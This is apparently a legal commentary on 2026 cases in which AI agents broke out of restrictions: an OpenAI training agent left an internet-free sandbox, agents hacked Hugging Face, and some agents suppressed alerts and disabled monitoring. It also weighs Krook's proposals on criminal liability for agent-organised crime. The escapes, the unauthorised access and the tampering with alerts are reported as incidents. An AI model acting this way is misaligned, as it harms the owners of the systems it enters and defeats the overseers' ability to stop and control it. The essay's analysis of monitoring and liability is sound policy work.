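California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent that should have had no internet access reached an outside chatbot during a training run. The state alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

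OpenAI's own report supports most of this. Mediafax reports that the alert came about fifteen minutes after the agent reached the chatbot. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but it took more than two hours for someone to stop the run by hand, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. A person therefore knew of the problem after about eighteen minutes, and the agent ran for roughly two and a half hours.

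The harm seems to have been slight. The agent sent the chatbot at least twenty questions, including one about the capital of France. But the same delay could have mattered a great deal in July. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, or roughly 150 to 180 an hour. At that pace, a two-hour delay after people learned of the agents would have allowed at least 300 more actions.

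Monitoring becomes supervision only if someone can and does act on what it detects before the harm occurs. In September, the reviewer had information, and someone evidently could stop the run, since someone eventually did, but OpenAI apparently had no reliable procedure for using the information to stop the run in time. Monitoring was still useful, because OpenAI found the fault within the hour, whereas it had taken 54 days to discover the entry into the Australian portal.

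It would have been better to stop the run first and let a person decide whether to restart it. Braking a car for every false alarm can cause accidents, but pausing a training run mainly loses money and time, so a company can tolerate many false alarms. It must also protect the alerts from tampering. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

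If the agent had been inside a private company's server, prosecutors could have used the acknowledged alert to argue that someone at OpenAI knew about the unauthorised access from the eighteenth minute. They would have had to base the charge on a failure to stop it, but the federal Act punishes people for accessing computers and does not expressly require them to stop a program.

It might also be unfair to charge the reviewer. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, so the reviewer may have assumed that it had. Investigators should first ask who was responsible for testing the automatic stop, and also who relied on monitoring without planning what would follow an alert. OpenAI's safety case assumed that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded", according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), but detection alone could not end the access.

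A law that depends on knowledge discourages companies from installing good alerts, because alerts create evidence of what staff knew. A company without them can say that nobody knew anything. American courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but this doctrine does not cover a company that was merely careless about monitoring. A legal duty to monitor dangerous tests, with organisational fault for companies that neglect it, would remove the advantage of having no alerts. California's SB 833, which did not pass, would not have done this because it covered only state agencies.

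### Investigations but no convictions

No court had ruled on the state's claims when International Business Times UK described them in November, and no criminal charges over the incidents appear to have become public by early December. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The Commission can fine AI companies under the EU's AI Act, but it cannot convict anyone. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests of this kind.

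### Krook's twenty combinations

The difficulty extends beyond hacking and beyond American law.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, asks who would be guilty, mainly under English law, if an AI agent organised a crime and hired people through online platforms to carry out parts of it. Krook considers five scenarios and four possible culprits in each: the user, the developer, the hired person and the agent itself. The agent is never liable. For the others, the answers are:

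| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns a lawful instruction into a crime | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user orders a crime | Yes | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents instruct one another | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

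Krook concludes that only one of the twenty combinations leads to clear criminal liability. In ten, liability depends on someone's knowledge, intent or negligence, and the other nine lead to no liability.

These totals make the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine combinations without liability concern the agent itself, which nobody can prosecute in any scenario. If a user orders a bank robbery, the user is guilty, so the agent's immunity leaves no gap. Some scenarios are also more common than others, so the totals do not show how often a real crime would go unpunished.

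The first scenario is the closest to the 2026 incidents. In Krook's example, a user asks an agent to make a lot of money and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. One hired person may have registered a company and another arranged a meeting, without either knowing what it was for. Krook thinks the user is not guilty because he intended no crime, and that the developer is not guilty because it did not foresee one. In the July test, OpenAI was both user and developer, since it built the agents and gave them their task. After repeated incidents, it would also be harder for OpenAI to claim that it had not foreseen the danger.

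### What Krook would change

Krook doubts that requiring a human in the loop would solve the problem, because agents make too many decisions for a person to approve each one. People could review only the critical decisions, but it is often unclear which decisions are critical. For example, sending an email is routine unless it contains a company's secrets. Companies also have a strong financial reason to do without supervisors.

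Krook would instead make users and hired people strictly liable for commonly known risks, and punish users who knowingly bypass an agent's safety restrictions. One model is the British law on dangerous animals, under which a keeper can be liable without fault for the harm an animal does. Krook accepts that foreseeability would probably still matter, because a user may have no reason to think a particular agent is dangerous.

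Strict civil liability would make sense here, especially with insurance. Strict criminal liability seems too harsh for someone who asked an ordinary commercial agent to book a holiday. That person can do little to make the agent safer and could not tell from general news reports about dangerous agents whether this one was likely to commit a crime.

The proposals for developers are more promising. Krook would make them strictly liable for harm to society as a whole, much as a chemical manufacturer can be liable when its waste reaches a river. He would also borrow the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", under which a court infers a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. A developer that did little testing and had poor safety procedures could count as reckless even if no individual employee was.

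This would suit the allegation that OpenAI's internal culture led to the Hugging Face attack. A court could examine how the company approved tests, what it monitored and how it responded to alerts, without having to identify one engineer who knew everything. But the court should require proof that the failures were serious and that the company had a realistic chance to correct them. Otherwise, it could treat any accident as evidence of a reckless culture.

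### Attributing an agent's conduct

Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to someone without making the system a legal person. This approach avoids the difficulties of punishing software. Krook points out, for example, that if one copy of an agent were banned, a user could start another.

A statute might provide that whatever an agent does while carrying out a company's task counts as the company's own act. The law would then treat OpenAI as having accessed Hugging Face's servers, even though no employee had done so. This would establish the conduct element of the crime.

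Attributing the agent's actions to the company would not establish the mental element of the offence, because the agent has no guilty knowledge to pass on. A legislature could combine attribution with Krook's approach to corporate fault and create an offence of recklessly allowing an agent to enter someone else's computer. The prosecution would have to prove that the company consciously ran a serious and unjustified risk, for instance by continuing its tests after learning that the automatic stop did not work.
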